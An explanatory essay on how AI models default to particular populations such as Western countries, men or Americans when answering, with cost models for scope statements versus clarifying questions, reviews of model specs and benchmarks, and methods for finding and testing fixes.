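More recent studies mostly find the Western lean again, but they disagree about which Western population the models most resemble. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models answering as a "typical person" gave values that resembled those of Catholic Europe. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a study that compared ten models with 20 countries. The models took a moderate middle position overall and matched the United States best. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that US values persist in Chinese models too.

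These results differ most from those on public rules in the effect of language. Asking in Chinese made models much more likely to describe China's laws. For values, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) cites studies in which changing the language didn't consistently reduce the Western skew, while naming a country could shift the answers towards that country's values.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated a well-known test with twelve models from US, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. The test uses ten survey questions to place countries and models on a map. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, as earlier models had.

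That half of the map is broad and usually includes Latin American countries such as Mexico and Argentina too. The ten models also differed widely on the other axis, from −1.72 for GPT-4o mini to 3.96 for a small Qwen model. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries.

Nguyen and Ahmad summarise the instability with a ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompt wordings) ÷ variation between models

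The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%), which makes it hard to say that one model is more Western than another. This result is weaker evidence against the claim that models share a Western lean, because the signal in this formula is the difference between models. If all twelve models gave the same strongly Western answer, that difference would be zero and the ratio would be infinite, even though the models would clearly share a Western lean.

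Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pose a more serious challenge in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's closest country could therefore depend on how the researcher laid out the options. Auditors should vary both the option order and the answer format, and report a lean only if it appears across these variations.

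Other researchers question whether models match any human population well. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared the value profiles of models with those of individual people. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range and varied less than any population. Larger commercial models were closest to people with optimistic, open-minded values, who exist in every country in different proportions. This fits the questionnaire result in *Which Humans?* and suggests that models can be closest to Western countries and still match them poorly.

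Survey questions also differ from what people usually type. Nguyen and Ahmad told the models to give only a score or an option. A user is more likely to ask, "Is it wrong to put my father in a care home?" An auditor could collect answers to such questions and record whether each one presents a single view as universal, explains that families and cultures differ, or asks about the father's situation. A model might give a balanced answer despite a clear lean on the survey, or assume that adult children live apart from their parents despite having no measurable lean.

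## Choosing between a plain answer, a stated assumption and a question

An audit may show that a model assumes men, adults or Americans, but its developer still has to decide what the model should do instead. When a question names no group, the model has five options. It can answer plainly, as if the group made no difference; add a scope statement such as "for adult men"; give the values for two or three groups; use the user's age, sex or country if they have already mentioned it; or ask before answering.

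### Comparing the costs

One way to choose is to estimate how much harm a plain answer would do on average:

expected cost of a plain answer = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

Each p is the chance that the question concerns someone in a group the answer doesn't fit, and each h is the harm the answer would do to that person. If the total expected harm is less than the inconvenience of extra words or an extra turn, the model should answer plainly. Otherwise it should state its assumption or ask a question, whichever is less inconvenient.

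Suppose the question "Is a haemoglobin of 12.3 low?" is equally likely to concern a man or a non-pregnant woman. By WHO's cut-offs, 12.3 is low for the man but not for the woman. This example uses invented penalties, in arbitrary points: 20 for missed anaemia, 2 for needless worry, 1 for asking a question and 0.2 for adding a clause.

| Reply | Cost if a man | Cost if a woman | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
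| "No, that's normal." | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| "Yes, that's low." | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| "Are you asking about a man or a woman?" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "That's low for a man." | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| "That's low for a man but normal for a woman who isn't pregnant." | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Giving the answers for both sexes burdens readers a fifth as much as asking which sex they mean, because they already know and can pick the right answer themselves. Giving only the answer for men, and saying so, is more of a burden than giving both, because a woman has to ask again to get an answer that applies to her.

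The two plain answers are wrong equally often, but errors from one do ten times as much harm as errors from the other. If a model can give only one answer, it should choose the one whose errors do less harm, even if another answer fits more people.

A doctor might reasonably rate the harm of needless worry at 5, or of a missed case of mild anaemia at 10. That would change the expected harm of the plain answers, but giving both cut-offs would still be better than asking. Both of those replies lead each reader to the right cut-off, so the ratings don't affect the comparison between them.

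Misreading could change the result. If a share *e* of readers apply the wrong half of the sentence, the average harm to them is 11 points (half of 20 plus half of 2), so the reply's expected loss is 0.2 + 11*e*. This exceeds the loss from asking a question once *e* is above about 7%. A developer can measure *e* by showing the reply to a few hundred people and asking each whether their own result is low.

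Asking a question can also fail, because some users leave without replying. If 5% leave, and the men among them never find out about their anaemia, the expected loss from asking rises from 1 point to 1.5 (1 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 20).

#### How many groups to include

The same arithmetic limits how many groups a model should add to an answer. Suppose each extra group adds a clause to read and leads another 1% of readers to pick the wrong value, at an average harm of 11 points. Each extra group then does 0.31 points of harm, including the extra reading. Three extra groups do 0.93 points of harm, slightly less than asking a question, while four do 1.24, which is more.

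Some factors aren't worth a clause. A woman with a haemoglobin of 12.3 who lives at 600 metres is anaemic by WHO's altitude correction, but only by 0.1 g/dL. Missing such a marginal case does much less harm than missing a clear one. If we count that harm as 1 point instead of 20, a clause on altitude is worth including only when more than one user in five is a woman living that high. A hospital chatbot in Madrid, which lies at about 650 metres, should probably include it. A general chatbot can leave it out until the user mentions where they live.

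### When a plain answer is enough, and when to ask first

An AI can answer "Is a sodium of 138 normal?" with a plain "yes" and not state which population it assumes. The figure lies within the published intervals for children, non-pregnant women and women in early pregnancy, so the answer misleads almost nobody. A sodium of 135 is slightly low by the Croatian limits for non-pregnant women but ordinary in early pregnancy. Even that difference doesn't justify stating the assumption to every reader. If one user in fifty is in early pregnancy and needless worry counts as 2 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.04 units.

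A plain answer is also right when everyone should do the same thing. A man or a woman who has had two weeks of headache with blurred vision and morning nausea needs urgent care, so a model should say so at once. The person's sex or pregnancy may matter to the doctor later, but the model shouldn't delay the advice to ask about them.

A child's drug dose often depends on weight. A common dose of paracetamol is 15 mg per kilogram, which comes to 90 mg for a 6 kg baby and 450 mg for a 30 kg ten-year-old. The volume to give also depends on the product. In the UK, 5 ml of the liquid for babies contains 120 mg, while 5 ml of the liquid for older children contains 250 mg.

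Suppose a dangerous overdose carries a penalty of 100 points, and one in ten questions about children's doses concerns a baby. A plain answer that fits a ten-year-old then has an average penalty of 10 points. A list covering six weight bands and two strengths has twelve entries. Its eleven extra clauses add 0.2 points each, and if 1% of parents pick an entry that gives a dangerous dose, that adds 1 point, for a total of 3.2. Asking for the child's weight and the strength on the bottle, in one message, has a penalty of 1 point. Asking is the best choice here because there are many groups, the errors are serious, and a parent can easily supply the facts.

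Urgency can rule out a clarifying question. A person who types "what number do I call for an ambulance" has no time to answer one, so the reply should give the most likely numbers and where each applies: 911 in the United States and Canada, 112 in the European Union, and 999 in the United Kingdom.

The drawbacks of each option also depend on the product. An extra clause takes longer to hear than to read, so it slows the user more in a voice assistant. Software that fills in one box on a form may have no user to ask and no room for a clause. Its developer should add a field for the population or country, or have the model leave the box empty and flag it.

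#### Small groups

An average can hide a group that always gets the wrong answer. Suppose that in an app for women's health, only one haemoglobin question in 200 concerns a man. Replying "No, that's normal" then has an expected loss of 0.1 points, less than the penalty for adding a clause, so the rule favours a plain answer. But every man who relies on it would miss his anaemia. A designer can prevent this by requiring a scope statement whenever a plain answer would make any group, however small, lose more than a set limit, such as 5 points per person.

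People outside the default group also repeatedly run into smaller problems when they ask about prices, wages or customs. *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), a survey by the AI company Cohere, describes a respondent in Egypt who asked for the average cost of a wedding and got estimates unrelated to local prices. In the same survey, 38% of the 81 respondents rated AI's understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10. That percentage is weak evidence about users in general, because the sample was small and self-selected through social media, and half of it came from technology and engineering.

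### Using what the user has already revealed

If a user has written "I'm a woman and I'm not pregnant", the model can answer for her without listing the cut-off for men. It has less reason to do this when it has only a hint. Suppose the user's first name suggests a woman and such guesses are right 95% of the time. Answering "No, that's normal" would still carry an average penalty of 1 point (0.05 × 20), the same as asking and five times the penalty for giving both cut-offs. A wrong answer is so much worse than a longer one that the model should give both cut-offs even when its guess is probably right, but it can use the guess to decide which group to mention first.

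The model also needs to check whom the information describes. A woman who mentioned her own pregnancy last week may be asking about her husband's blood test today. If the model assumes the test is hers, a phrase such as "in early pregnancy" in the answer lets her notice the mistake.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI added a subsection called "consider context carefully" to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises it as an instruction to use what is known about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. Where possible, the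 model should use this information silently or work it in naturally.

It is often polite for an AI to use what it remembers about a user without saying so, but this causes a problem when it compares her with a norm. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that a user is 12 weeks pregnant, and she asks whether a creatinine of 80 µmol/L is normal. If it applies the range for pregnancy and replies only "That's high", she can't tell which range it used, and she may be alarmed to find 80 within the range printed on her laboratory report. "That's high for early pregnancy, although it would be normal otherwise" seems better, because it names the population without announcing where the model got the information.

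Replies that other people will read need more care. In an example from OpenAI's new Spec, a user asks ChatGPT for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, and ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation (Loupia, 2026, *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*). By the same reasoning, a model should include a scope statement about pregnancy in a private answer about a blood test but leave it out of an email it drafts to the user's employer.

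### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's guidance on ambiguous requests has changed more in wording than in direction. The February 2025 version included the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This rule was a guideline, the weakest kind in the document. The October 2025 version told models to reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). Under that version, context can implicitly override a guideline. A developer's request for one-word answers could therefore stop a model from stating its assumption, much as the instruction to give only one answer brought out the US default in Wang and Suresh's test.

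OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values that the current version builds on, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. Mowshowitz reports that when a question is ambiguous, the model should answer for every plausible interpretation if possible and ask for clarification as needed. For haemoglobin, that means giving both cut-offs, which is also the reply in the table that takes the least effort. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the update is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. Choosing between listing twelve doses and asking a question is one such case.

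Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly asks Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also counts needless caveats as a failure and warns against making assumptions about a user's age from inconclusive signs. Neither company gives a numerical threshold, so developers who build on these models have to set one for their product.

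These documents also do not guarantee what users get. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". When OpenAI tested earlier models, the later GPT-5 models among them scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. Those tests covered every text-related part of the Spec, so a model could reach that score and still rarely state its assumptions.

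#### How HealthBench scores context-seeking

Part of OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of health advice, measures context-seeking, meaning whether a model asks for important facts that the user left out. The whole test contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors wrote the marking criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Another language model judges which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

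The global health part of HealthBench sorts questions by whether local conditions matter and whether the conversation makes them clear. An audit of country defaults needs the same distinction. When OpenAI released the test, its models did worse on context-seeking than on recognising emergencies.

A better reply can score lower when the criteria reward asking questions. Suppose a marking scheme for the haemoglobin question gave 7 points for asking about sex and 5 for the correct cut-off. A reply that gave both cut-offs without asking would earn 5 of the 12 points, while a question alone would earn 7, although it serves the user less well. Anyone using HealthBench to judge this behaviour should read the criteria for a sample of conversations and check whether a reply that covers each group can get full marks.

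### What caveats and questions cost users

The most common objection to scope statements is that caveats tire readers and make the answer harder to find. There is some support for this. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), a master's thesis on underspecified questions, cites work by Herlihy and colleagues (2024) on chatbots that hedge by writing long replies. The extra length makes communication less efficient and users less satisfied.

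That is a good argument against paragraphs of warnings, but a much weaker one against adding the words "for adult men". It also supports omitting scope statements where they make no difference. If every answer about sodium included a note on pregnancy, users would learn to skip such notes and might then skip the one about creatinine. In the cost example, that would raise the share of readers who apply the wrong figure.

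#### Whether people mind clarifying questions

Studies of web search suggest that the quality of a clarifying question matters more than whether one is asked. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that high-quality questions improved people's search results and satisfaction, while questions of low or middling quality left people worse off than if they had been asked nothing.

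*Asking Clarifying Questions* (2023), a study with 89 participants, found that a good question could partly make up for an earlier bad one. Showing only the good questions gave better results with less effort than showing all of them.

Search engines show results alongside a clarifying question, but a chatbot that asks first may give the user nothing until they reply, so the question could be a greater burden in a chat. A model can avoid much of that burden by giving a useful partial answer before it asks: "It's 21 in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. Which country are you in?" Users in either country can stop reading, and the others lose little.

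#### Sensitive questions

Asking for someone's sex, pregnancy status or race can be intrusive, particularly when the user only wanted a number and can't see why the question is relevant. Giving values for each group avoids this, because users can find the value that applies to them without revealing private information. This is another reason to prefer giving both cut-offs for haemoglobin.

When a model has to ask a question, it should ask for the fact that changes the answer. Before advising on a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy, it should ask whether the person could be pregnant. Asking for their sex instead would bring up a personal detail without establishing whether they could be pregnant. A model should rarely ask about race, because it can often mention a more direct test instead, such as the one for Duffy-null status.

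Some people will prefer not to share a fact about themselves, even when it is relevant. A model can tell them how the answer would differ depending on that fact and let them choose whether to share it.

#### Users who don't know what matters

Many users don't know that they should name their group to get a better answer, so the problem can't be left to them. Huang gives the example of Llama 3.3 70B answering the question "When did we become a unified country?" as if it were about the United States. A Dutch user would spot that mistake immediately, but a cut-off of 13.0 g/dL doesn't show which country or sex it applies to. Huang points out that on an unfamiliar topic, users may lack the knowledge to notice the bias and may act on the wrong information.

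For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to language models, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home. This was partly because users often left out details the models needed, and partly because they misunderstood the replies.

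A model should ask about specific details, as in "Is this result from a child, or from someone who is pregnant?", because a general question like "Can you tell me more?" leaves users to guess which details matter. It should also ask only for things that people can reasonably know. Most users know a child's age, but few know their Duffy status or which instrument their laboratory uses. If the user can't answer, the model should give values for each group.

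### Wording that readers can use

The *New England Journal of Medicine* prints a note on scope with the laboratory tables in its case reports from Massachusetts General Hospital. According to the note, reference values depend on many factors, including the patient population and the laboratory's methods. The hospital's ranges are for adults who aren't pregnant and have no medical condition that could affect the results, so they "may therefore not be appropriate for all patients".

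The note works because readers can check each condition against the patient in front of them. "Ranges vary between individuals" would also be true, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether the range applied to them. The note's length suits a table of thirty results, but a chatbot could shorten it to "These ranges are for adults who aren't pregnant or ill" and add the hospital's name if the figures came from there.

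The note doesn't give the right range for the people it excludes. Doctors can look that range up, but most chatbot users can't easily. When one or two groups account for most of the exceptions, a reply to a chatbot user should include the ranges for those groups too.

| Question | Weak reply | What is wrong with it | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a haemoglobin of 12.3 low? | "Normal ranges vary, so please consult a doctor." | Names no group and gives no answer | "It's mildly low for a man (the cut-off is 13.0 g/dL) but normal for a woman who isn't pregnant (12.0)." |
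| Is a creatinine of 80 normal for a woman? | "Yes, 80 is typically normal." | "Typically" hides the exception | "Yes, unless she's pregnant. In early pregnancy, 80 µmol/L is high." |
| What's the drinking age? | "As an American, you can drink at 21." | Presents a guess about the user as fact | "It's 21 in the United States, 20 in Japan and 18 in the United Kingdom. If you're somewhere else, tell me where." |
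| How long is a normal working week? | "40 hours." | Gives one country's custom without naming it | "Full-time work in the United States is usually 40 hours a week. France sets the standard at 35." |
| How much paracetamol can I give my child? | "What are your child's age, sex, weight, ethnicity, allergies and medical history?" | Asks for too much and doesn't explain why | "How much does your child weigh, and what strength is printed on the bottle? The safe dose depends on both." |

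The scope statement should be in the same sentence as the figure. People skim long replies and copy numbers out of them, and they won't also copy a note four paragraphs down. Words such as "typically", "generally" and "for most people" don't count as scope statements, because a reader can't tell from them who the exceptions are.

Saying which group a figure applies to is also better than guessing which group the reader belongs to. "For men, the cut-off is 13.0" is correct whoever reads it, while "as a man, your cut-off is 13.0" is wrong for half the people in the example and may offend some of them. The second version makes a claim about the reference population and a guess about the user, so an auditor should record two assumptions.

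## Finding the cause of a default and changing it

The right way to get the reply developers want depends on why the model assumes a particular group. If it gives the men's haemoglobin cut-off because its system prompt requires a single number, changing the prompt may be enough. If nobody has measured a value in women, neither a new prompt nor more training will supply it.

To narrow down the cause, the auditor names the group in the question, as in "in non-pregnant women", and compares the answer with the published value. If the answer is right, the model has learned the figure but doesn't select it when the question leaves out the group. If the answer is wrong, either the model hasn't learned the figure or there is none to learn. The table gives a more specific check for each possible cause.

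| Possible cause | How to check | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that demand one answer | Remove the instruction and ask again | Experimental, for countries |
| Research on a narrow group | Look for published values for other groups | Well documented in the research itself; the effect on chatbots is conjecture |
| Text that omits the group or treats men as typical | Train two models on the same text, one with the group labelled | Experimental for countries, with a small effect; correlational for sex |
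| Too little text from some groups | Train one model with that text and one without it | Experimental, for predicting news articles |
| Instruction tuning | Compare the model before and after tuning | Experimental for countries, but the mechanism is uncertain |
| Raters who prefer answers without a scope statement | Ask people to choose between replies with and without one | Conjecture |

### Research on a narrow group

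Radiation protection has an unusually well-documented default person. A radiation dose is the energy that each kilogram of tissue absorbs, so calculating it requires knowing the masses of the organs. According to *The reference individual of radiation protection*, physiological models have used a 70 kg "standard man", a typical Western adult male, since at least the 1920s. In 1949 health physicists from the United States, the UK and Canada agreed on one version so that they could compare their dose estimates. It specified the masses of 25 organs and tissues.

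The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) later published a much fuller description, *Report of the Task Group on Reference Man* (1975). Its Reference Man was a "Caucasian" aged 20 to 30 who was 170 cm tall and weighed 70 kg, as *What Is a 2021 Reference Body?* explains. The report also described a woman of 160 cm and 58 kg, although its title doesn't mention her.

A later ICRP revision covered both sexes at six ages, from newborn to adult. But according to the abstract of *Reference values for basic human anatomical and physiological characteristics*, the task group used data on Western Europeans and North Americans because those populations were well studied. A model that remembered every number in the revision would still describe a largely WEIRD population.

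Even the difference between an adult man and woman affects the result. *Accuracy of patient-specific CT organ doses from Monte Carlo simulations* reproduces ICRP values in which a man's thyroid weighs 20 g and a woman's 17 g. The same absorbed energy therefore gives the woman's thyroid a dose about 18% higher (20 ÷ 17).

Some figures combine groups on purpose. The *EANM guidance document*, on testing new radioactive drugs, explains that "effective dose" estimates the harm to a population with equal numbers of both sexes and a full range of ages. A model that presents it as one patient's risk is using the wrong reference population, even though the number is correct.

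The 70 kg adult still appears in research on chatbots. The imaginary patient in Meyer and colleagues' test had Reference Man's height and weight, perhaps by coincidence, whether the patient was a man or a woman.

An auditor can use drug doses to investigate the cause of a default. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended excluding women who could become pregnant from early drug trials, a policy it reversed in 1993. In 2013 it halved the recommended starting dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg for ordinary tablets, because women clear the drug more slowly. Two decades of earlier text give the higher dose. If a model answers "10 mg" when asked about women, it has probably learned the old advice. If it answers "5 mg" for women but "10 mg" when the question names no sex, it has learned the right figure for women but doesn't use it unless the question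 mentions them.

### What the training text leaves out

Models learn from web text, where writers often use words for "person" much as they use words for men. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) measured this in a collection of more than 630 billion words from 2017. The study used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts have similar numbers. It compared 30 words for people, such as "somebody" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women.

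The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women, by a little under half a standard deviation. In a related pattern, words for men were about as close to words for personality traits raters considered feminine as to those they considered masculine, while words for women were closer to the feminine ones. Panda and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in the reasons models gave for guessing "male" or "female".

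Bailey and colleagues studied word embeddings, though, not a chatbot. An embedding of this kind gives a word the same numbers wherever it occurs, while a modern language model takes the whole question into account. A general lean towards men also can't explain why three of the four models in Tsintsiper and colleagues' test labelled most patients female. Web text may well contribute to a male default, but a correlation in the text doesn't show how much.

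The evidence on countries is better because researchers have changed the training text and measured the result. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained pairs of small models from scratch on the same English-language news. They put the web address, country and continent at the top of every article for one model in each pair, and left them out for the other.

The researchers tested the models on 1,700 questions whose answers differ between two countries, such as which agency publishes census figures. Each prompt included a country label. A model passed a question if it ranked each country's own answer above the other's. At 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the model trained with labels passed 24.1% of the questions, and the one trained without them passed 21.4%. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%.

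So missing labels are a cause, but a small one in this test. The better model still failed on about three quarters of the pairs. The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much of the gap comes from chance differences between training runs.

The same study tested whether labels can make up for missing text. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models with one continent's text left out at a time, and the models were worse at predicting news from the missing continent, with or without labels. This supports the idea that a model handles a population poorly when it was trained on little text from it. However, how well a model predicts articles doesn't directly show which country's drinking age it will give.

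### Tuning, raters and instructions

Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that US bias rose with instruction tuning because tuning teaches models to be helpful by listing more answers, and the added answer is usually the one for the United States. If so, models that add more answers after tuning should also spread them more evenly across countries that share a language. The correlation was in the expected direction (0.47), but with so few model pairs it could be due to chance (p = 0.146).

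Developers usually tune a model first on example conversations and then on people's or other models' preferences between replies. To find which stage matters, an auditor would need to compare versions from each stage, not just the first and last. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models at several of these stages, so an auditor could put the same questions to each version. If the default became much more common after preference training, the raters' choices would be a likely cause. The auditor could test this directly by showing raters pairs of replies that are identical except that one includes the words "for adult men". If raters tend to choose the reply without those words, training on their choices would teach the model to leave them out.

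Instructions are much easier to test. Wang and Suresh's instruction to give only one answer roughly tripled the share of English replies about US rules, while asking for concise replies barely changed it. Developers who want short answers should therefore ask for concise replies rather than a single answer.

A strict output format can also remove useful information. Meyer and colleagues prompted models to return only two limits and a unit, and 8% of the replies broke the format. Some of those included a note that the limits depend on the laboratory's method, or a request for more information about the patient. The researchers had to exclude these replies from the analysis, but a product that does the same will discard the model's statements about when its limits apply.

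### Remedies, from least to most effort

#### Supplying the missing fact

The easiest way to correct the default for a blood test is to give the model the range printed on the laboratory report. Otherwise, the model may use a different range each time. Meyer and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. They also recommend that chatbots refuse to interpret a result without the range, which seems too strict for haemoglobin, where a reply with both WHO cut-offs helps most users. The printed range can also be wrong for the patient, for example when the laboratory doesn't know that she is pregnant, so the model should still check whom the range describes.

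For facts that vary by country, a product can give the model the user's location. Veselovsky and colleagues measured the effect by adding a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" to questions with two possible answers, one local and one American. For Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh, Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 55% to 62% of the time without the added sentence, only slightly more often than chance, and 86% to 91% of the time with it.

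Naming the United States in English questions also helped American users, raising the share of suitable answers from 60% to 90%. So the model's answers without a location didn't reliably fit the United States either.

When models wrote 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, stating a country had the side effect of making the versions more alike and, according to another language model, more stereotyped. This doesn't matter when a user asks for the emergency number in Turkey, because every answer should be the same. But when a user asks for a story or help planning a wedding, the product might do better to leave the location out unless the user mentions it.

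#### Allowing the model to abstain

Panda and colleagues changed their prompt for guessing who wrote a question, telling models not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" when the question contained no clear clue. Guesses about sex and race almost disappeared. Similarly, most models stopped guessing patients' sex when Tsintsiper and colleagues let them abstain. With Panda and colleagues' new prompt, guesses that the writer was well educated persisted the most, and Claude 3.5 Haiku also kept guessing income and location more often than the other models.

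The paper charts the drop but gives no overall percentage. It also can't separate the effects of the two changes to the prompt, since the original version had no "Unknown" option. A third prompt, with that option but no warning about stereotypes, would show how much the warning adds.

A model could reply "Unknown" and then give the men's cut-off in its next answer. Panda and colleagues don't report whether the new prompt changed ordinary answers. Developers should therefore treat an abstention prompt as a fix for software that profiles users, and test its effect on ordinary answers separately.

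#### Requiring a scope statement

Developers can ask for the behaviour directly in a system prompt: "If the right figure depends on age, sex, pregnancy or country and the user hasn't said which applies, name the group in the same sentence as the figure. Otherwise, don't mention groups." The effect of this instruction will vary between models, so developers need to measure it on their own product.

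A likely failure is that the model changes its wording but keeps the same figure. Panda and colleagues found that several models described their guesses about users as speculative or biased and made them anyway. Similarly, a model might learn to write "for women" in front of 13.0 g/dL. That would be worse than a silent default, because the label gives a woman good reason to trust a number that doesn't apply to her.

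#### Steering the model's internal representations

A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Steering changes those numbers while the model is writing, with no change to the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues ran many questions through Gemma 2 9B with and without a sentence naming the user's country, and calculated the average difference at a given layer:

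steering vector = average numbers with the country − average numbers without it

They then scaled this vector by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations as it answered questions that didn't name the country. The table shows how often the model chose the answer that fitted the country.

| Questions about | Country not stated | Steered | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
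| Personal names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Culture, written by another AI model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| Culture, from an existing test | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Steering nearly doubled the score for cities but hardly changed the answers to broader cultural questions. Stating the country worked better in every row. Steering had an advantage in the stories, which were about as varied as those written with no country stated and less stereotyped than those written with one stated.

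The researchers also averaged vectors from several countries into a general one and applied it to a country they had left out. It raised the share of local answers for the four non-English-speaking countries to between 64% and 69%. This vector strengthens whichever culture the language suggests, so it would presumably push the answers given to a Chinese student in Boston who writes in Chinese further towards China's rules.

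Steering also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have. The experiment covered one small model and only countries and cultures, so it doesn't show whether a similar vector could make a model answer a haemoglobin question for women instead of men.

#### Further training

Training takes more computing than any other remedy. Each 1-billion-parameter model in *MAPLE* took about five days on four specialised processors, and the models behind today's chatbots are far larger. For developers who are training a model anyway, keeping the web address with each document adds little work. The address alone provided most of the benefit for predicting news text, and country and continent labels added little. The labelled 3-billion-parameter model also scored significantly higher on three of six other tests of cultural knowledge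 and opinion.

Training an existing model further takes less compute than training a new one, but it can replace one default with another, as the female-led scripts of the Swahili model UlizaLlama3 suggest.

Specialised training may also help some users more than others. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. Gemma 3 27B scored 9.7 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more training text. For MedGemma, a medical model built on Gemma 3, the gap was at least 13.6 points. A developer who trains a model to handle pregnancy better in English should therefore also check its answers in other languages.

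### Checking that a fix works

The developer should give the model the same unmarked and marked prompts before and after the change. The test should also include questions that need no scope statement, such as whether a sodium of 138 is normal, and urgent questions where the advice should come first, such as the one about a two-week headache with blurred vision. The next table shows invented results for a new system prompt, with 100 questions of each type.

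| Type of question | What the auditor counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group matters but is missing | Replies that name a group | 30 | 90 |
| Group matters but is missing | Replies that name a group and give its correct figure | 28 | 72 |
| Group matters and the question names it | Replies with the correct figure | 95 | 94 |
| Group doesn't matter | Replies with a needless caveat or question | 4 | 35 |

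After the change, the number of replies that attach a wrong figure to a named group rose from 2 to 18, and needless caveats and questions became almost nine times as common. The top row shows neither problem, so on its own it makes the change look like a success.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what users ask. Suppose that in 100 of every 1,000 questions the answer depends on the group and the user doesn't specify it, while in the other 900 the group doesn't matter. The new prompt then produces 44 more replies with a correct scope statement, but also 279 more with a needless caveat or question. The developer could limit the instruction to a list of topics, such as haemoglobin, creatinine and drinking ages, and supply the correct figures with it. That should reduce both kinds of error, and the developer could check by running the same test again.

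#### Scoring the replies

A program can check figures, but longer answers need a written scoring rule. *HealMed* includes one that comes close to what an audit needs. A judge model, GPT-5.5, decides whether a medical answer contains demographic bias, stereotypes, or advice that may be "inapplicable or unsafe for relevant patient groups". The rule covers age, sex, pregnancy, race or ethnicity, geography, other illnesses, disability and social circumstances. "Yes" counts as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. This score is separate from the answer's overall quality score.

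Fewer than 3% of answers had this problem in any language group, but that may be weak evidence that silent defaults are rare. Many of the test's questions may have the same answer for everyone. The scoring also combines certainty with frequency, so a rate of 2.5% across 400 answers could come from ten clear problems or twenty possible ones.

The researchers compared the judge's five main quality scores with those of medical experts on 45 answers each in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Agreement ranged from good in Thai (0.77, where 1 is perfect) to very poor in Japanese (0.11). The comparison did not cover how well the judge spots an answer that fits only men.

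An auditor can adapt the rule by splitting it into separate questions:

- Does the correct answer differ between groups that the user might mean?
- Does the reply name the group its figure applies to?
- Is the figure correct for that group?
- Does the reply include a caveat or question that makes no difference?

People should check a sample of the judge model's decisions, as in any audit that uses one. Giving the judge the published values also makes it less likely to share the tested model's default.

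#### Ruling out a false improvement

Developers tend to adjust a prompt until it passes the questions they are testing it on. Keeping half the questions hidden until the end shows whether the fix also works on questions the prompt wasn't adjusted for. Comparing the fix with a placebo system prompt of the same length, such as one about punctuation, shows whether the instruction about groups caused the change.

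The test should also include some questions that force a single answer, because the model may have replaced one default with another. A model that used to give 13.0 and now gives 12.0 every time has stopped assuming men, but it will tell a man with 12.3 that his result is normal.
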